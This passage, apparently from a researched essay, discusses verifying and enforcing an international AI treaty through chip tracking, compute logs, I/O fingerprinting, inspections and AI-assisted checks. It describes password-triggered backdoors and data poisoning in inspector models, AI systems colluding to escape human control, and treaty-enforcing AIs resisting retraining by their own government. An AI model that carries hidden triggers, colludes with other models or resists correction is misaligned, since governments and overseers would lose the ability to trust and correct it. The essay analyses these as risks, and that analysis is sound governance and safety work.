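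Lifland's fallback is close to Shulman's second-best outcome, so they differ mainly over what to do first. Shulman objected in 2024 to a pause by one side, and a long one would use up much of a three-month lead. Lifland accepts that loss for the sake of the signal. Giving up part of a lead shows a country's intentions more convincingly than a speech does, but the signal is worth sending only if Chinese leaders might respond to it.

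Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, are sure that China would sign a treaty and then cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control, and they accuse China of ignoring the parts of trade agreements it dislikes. China is also behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

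That last point could also favor a deal, because a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to want it called off, and might keep the deal for that reason. A short American lead means the United States gives up less by agreeing to stop, but also that a small amount of cheating could put China in front.

Dodge and Hochberg also think an agreement would be almost impossible to verify, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could detect. This is a strong objection to banning particular uses of AI. It is a weaker objection to limiting how fast companies build new models, which depends more on chips and electricity than on what people ask a model to do. Dodge and Hochberg reply that inspectors couldn't cap chips or electricity either.

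In their historical cases, the cheater could expect to benefit. Germany stood to gain from rearming in secret, and a country that breaks a trade rule can expect to keep the money. In Shulman's case, a government that secretly ran an intelligence explosion would risk its own overthrow along with everyone else's. Cheating would look much less attractive to Chinese leaders if they put that risk as high as Shulman does. But if they think it is negligible, the shared interest he relies on won't restrain them, and the agreement would depend entirely on catching a violation in time.

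## How AI could help verify and enforce a treaty

A treaty needs a way to stop violations as well as a way to catch them in time. In nuclear arms control, different bodies handle these two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations but mostly refers them to governments, through the UN Security Council, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Shulman has suggested that AI could help with both verification and enforcement, though his ideas about how changed a good deal between 2011 and 2024.

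In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong were thinking mainly of enforcement. They thought that if early AI systems caused no catastrophe and gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on. But a country strong enough to impose rules on everyone else could also ignore them, and its rivals would fear that. By 2024 Shulman wanted the enforcement of rules on AI to reflect "multiple political factions, multiple countries".

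In 2023 Patel asked Shulman how AI could solve coordination problems between nations. Shulman mostly discussed how governments would respond to shared evidence of danger. The closest he came to describing an AI tool was "mind reading", meaning methods for examining a model's internal workings to find out whether it plans to take over. Such methods couldn't show whether a foreign government was keeping its promises. He took up that problem with 80,000 Hours in 2024, when Wiblin asked how two hostile governments could trust the same AI model.

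### Why a rival's model is suspect

A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes software or an AI model switch behaviour when it receives a secret signal. Suppose the United States and China used an American model to judge whether both were keeping a treaty. A model with a backdoor might judge fairly in every test that Chinese experts ran, then start overlooking American violations once somebody sent it a password.

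Shulman compared checking an AI for backdoors with checking Windows. Russia or China can search Windows for deliberate flaws, and might stop buying it if they found even one, but they can't be sure of finding them all. With AI there are more places to look, because the backdoor might be in the ordinary software that runs the model, or in the model itself if somebody tampered with its training data. Testers won't guess the signal that triggers it, since even a password of twenty random letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities.

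He hoped researchers would learn to find these hidden behaviors, or to make them harmless through further training or by having several models vote. Governments have their own reasons to fund this work. An army that relies on a contractor's AI, for example, has to worry that a code word could make the AI serve the contractor instead.

Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect the training data and then retrain the model from scratch to confirm that they got the same result. Shulman thought this was too optimistic. People have slipped deliberate flaws into open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and even a full history of every change and every meeting might not reveal them. If someone had poisoned the data to plant a backdoor, retraining would reproduce it. Records still help, because keeping more of them gives a cheater more chances to make a mistake.

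Shulman also wanted each side to have people it trusts among those who create, train or audit a model. He gave the domestic example that Republicans might more readily believe a model from Elon Musk's company than one from a firm they see as hostile. Under a treaty, American and Chinese engineers could both watch the training, run their own tests and refuse to approve a model that worried them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine two countries jointly building an "evaluations bot". It would have full access to a secret model, run experiments on it and report only the conclusion, whereas a foreign inspector might pass the secrets to their own government. They guessed that developing the bot would take one to four years. The bot would also need a computer that both sides trust, and each side might suspect the other of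 tampering with the chips. Building a data centre that both could trust might also take years.

### Cross-examination by a weaker model

Shulman also suggested a method that doesn't require a shared model. Checking an argument can be easier than coming up with it, so a country that is behind in AI could use its own weaker model to question its rival's stronger one. The stronger model would have to follow strict rules, such as committing to its predictions before an experiment, letting cameras record the experiment and giving consistent answers. If the rules were good enough, it could convince the weaker model of true claims but not false ones. Shulman mentioned an early test in which researchers had GPT-4 try to slip backdoors into programs past various checks. The checks helped but were not perfect.

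Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Country A, which has the stronger model, says that the 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in its data centre spent the past month only answering users' questions. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would need about 700,000 hours for a run at the limit. All 10,000 could finish it in three days, using about a tenth of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours. To hide the run, Country A would have to falsify about a tenth of its records.

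Country B has prepared for this with a device, accepted by both sides, that has recorded fingerprints of the data entering and leaving the data centre throughout the month. A fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device. A's model now submits a log that accounts for every chip-hour. B's model picks 30 chip-hours at random and has the work repeated on guarded computers to check whether the results match the fingerprints. If a tenth of the log is false and repeating the work always exposes a false entry, the chance that all 30 checks miss is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. B would therefore catch A about 96 per cent of the time, even though its model could not have written the log.

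But A's model might find a way to falsify the log that B's checks would miss. If it discovered how to answer the same questions with a tenth less computing, A could log the old, slower method and spend the time saved on training. B would still get the right answers when it repeated each job. To catch this, B's model would have to discover the faster method for itself, which is harder for a weaker model. Baker and colleagues list a closely related task, estimating how efficiently a data centre could do a given job, among the problems that still need research.

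B would do better to measure something harder to disguise, such as how much data the chips send one another. Scher and Thiergart calculate that when groups of 128 chips train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B together, each group has to send about 812 gigabytes of updates roughly every six seconds. Over a link limited to one megabit a second, a single exchange would take about 75 days, but the text of questions and answers could still get through. Inspectors could use visits and cameras to confirm, without reading any code, that only slow links connected the groups. Compression and less frequent exchanges would let training run over slower links, so the limit would need a wide margin.

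### If the inspectors are compromised

Shulman raised the main objection himself when he and Patel were discussing how an AI takeover could happen. Patel asked whether AI might help countries verify each other's intentions. Shulman said it could in a number of ways, but that in this scenario "all the AIs in the world have been subverted", so inspectors working for the other AI systems would report that everything was fine. Scher and Thiergart likewise warn that a misaligned AI might sabotage the treaty it was supposed to protect.

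Cross-examination protects against a dishonest witness only if the examiner is honest. If Americans had put a backdoor in their model, a Chinese model would have no reason to cover for it. But if training had given both models a similar goal of escaping human control, they might work together against both governments. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI systems can already misbehave together. A much weaker examiner might be unable to collude in this way, but it would also miss more lies.

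AI inspectors may also arrive too late for the treaty Shulman has in mind, which must be working by the time AI is about to automate AI research. An AI that can audit a frontier data centre unaided probably needs many of the same skills as one that can do frontier research, so the two are likely to arrive at about the same time. Governments would then have to decide whether to trust the AI inspector in the months when they most needed it, before anyone had solved alignment. The first treaty would therefore have to rely on other checks. AI could still do narrower work, such as sorting through satellite images and power records, where people can confirm what it finds.

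### Checks that rely on chips and people

The most complete proposal comes from Shulman's former employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing access to them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

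Better software would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would not need approval. If software efficiency doubled every month, as Shulman thinks it might during an intelligence explosion, the same drop would take less than seven months. The draft therefore also bans some research, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research.

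Scher and colleagues also object to waiting. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive checks. In 2024, about ten chips were enough to run some of the best models, fewer than the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. An intelligence explosion would need vastly more chips, so inspectors might still notice one. They would be much less likely to notice a small secret project that used a stolen or hidden copy of a model to look for better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart's best answer is to confine dangerous models to a few heavily guarded data centres, but security good enough to stop a determined government could take many years to build.

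Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they do, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The devices and the analysis need development |
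| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard chips are working | Cheats may be able to fake the expected readings |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

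The last three need little new technology. The first three are likely to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

Suppose that each of the six layers catches half of all violations. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss a violation is 0.5⁶, so together they catch about 98 per cent. If they always miss the same violations, they catch only 50 per cent. Using one AI system to analyse the data from all three technical layers would make such a shared failure more likely. If somebody subverted that system, only the three layers that depend on people would remain, catching 87.5 per cent if they failed independently.

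These layers must also cover every way of cheating. Even excellent monitoring of known data centres won't detect a secret one, and a sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should focus on tracking chips, because a government could spread a project over many small sites. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs only about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

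The verification methods closest to ready could weaken just when a late treaty would depend on them. Whistleblowers and interviews work because a large project employs many people, any of whom might talk. Once AI does most of the research, a government could run a secret project with a few loyal officials.

Physical inspection is the best-tested method. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. After studying 33 arms control treaties, they recommend monitoring AI continuously and visiting sites where something looks wrong. Unusual readings would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful protector. Even limited AI assistance would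 help with staffing, which would be difficult because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers can earn over $500,000.

Inspectors could begin with existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre visits as already possible, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Governments could practise verification before a treaty exists by checking where exported chips end up, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests.

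### Stopping a violation

Detection alone doesn't stop a country that is willing to break the treaty openly. The draft treaty relies on diplomacy and sanctions, and on action to disrupt the project if those fail. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a ban on automated armies, like a ban on nuclear weapons, needs a system in which "any attempt to break that arrangement is itself stopped". Limits on AI development need such a system at least as much, though he wasn't discussing them. The forbidden run in the data centre example took three days, and sanctions usually take far longer to hurt.

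Chips that block forbidden computations would act fast enough to enforce a treaty. Baker and colleagues note that such hardware would verify and enforce the rules at the same time. But anyone who controlled the blocking mechanism might be able to shut down a rival's data centres, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

AI systems might also refuse to help violate a treaty. Scher and Thiergart discuss an agreement to train models to refuse. If AI did most of a government's research, most of its researchers would then refuse to help it cheat. Scher and Thiergart guess that making this work could take anywhere from one year to a hundred, partly because a government could retrain its models or hide a password in them that turns off the refusals. Shulman saw a similar problem with automated soldiers, which would be little protection against a coup if they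 refused illegal orders but let the plotters reprogram them. An AI that enforced a treaty would likewise have to resist its own government's attempts to retrain it. If it had misunderstood the treaty, or had goals its makers never intended, that resistance would also make it very hard to correct.
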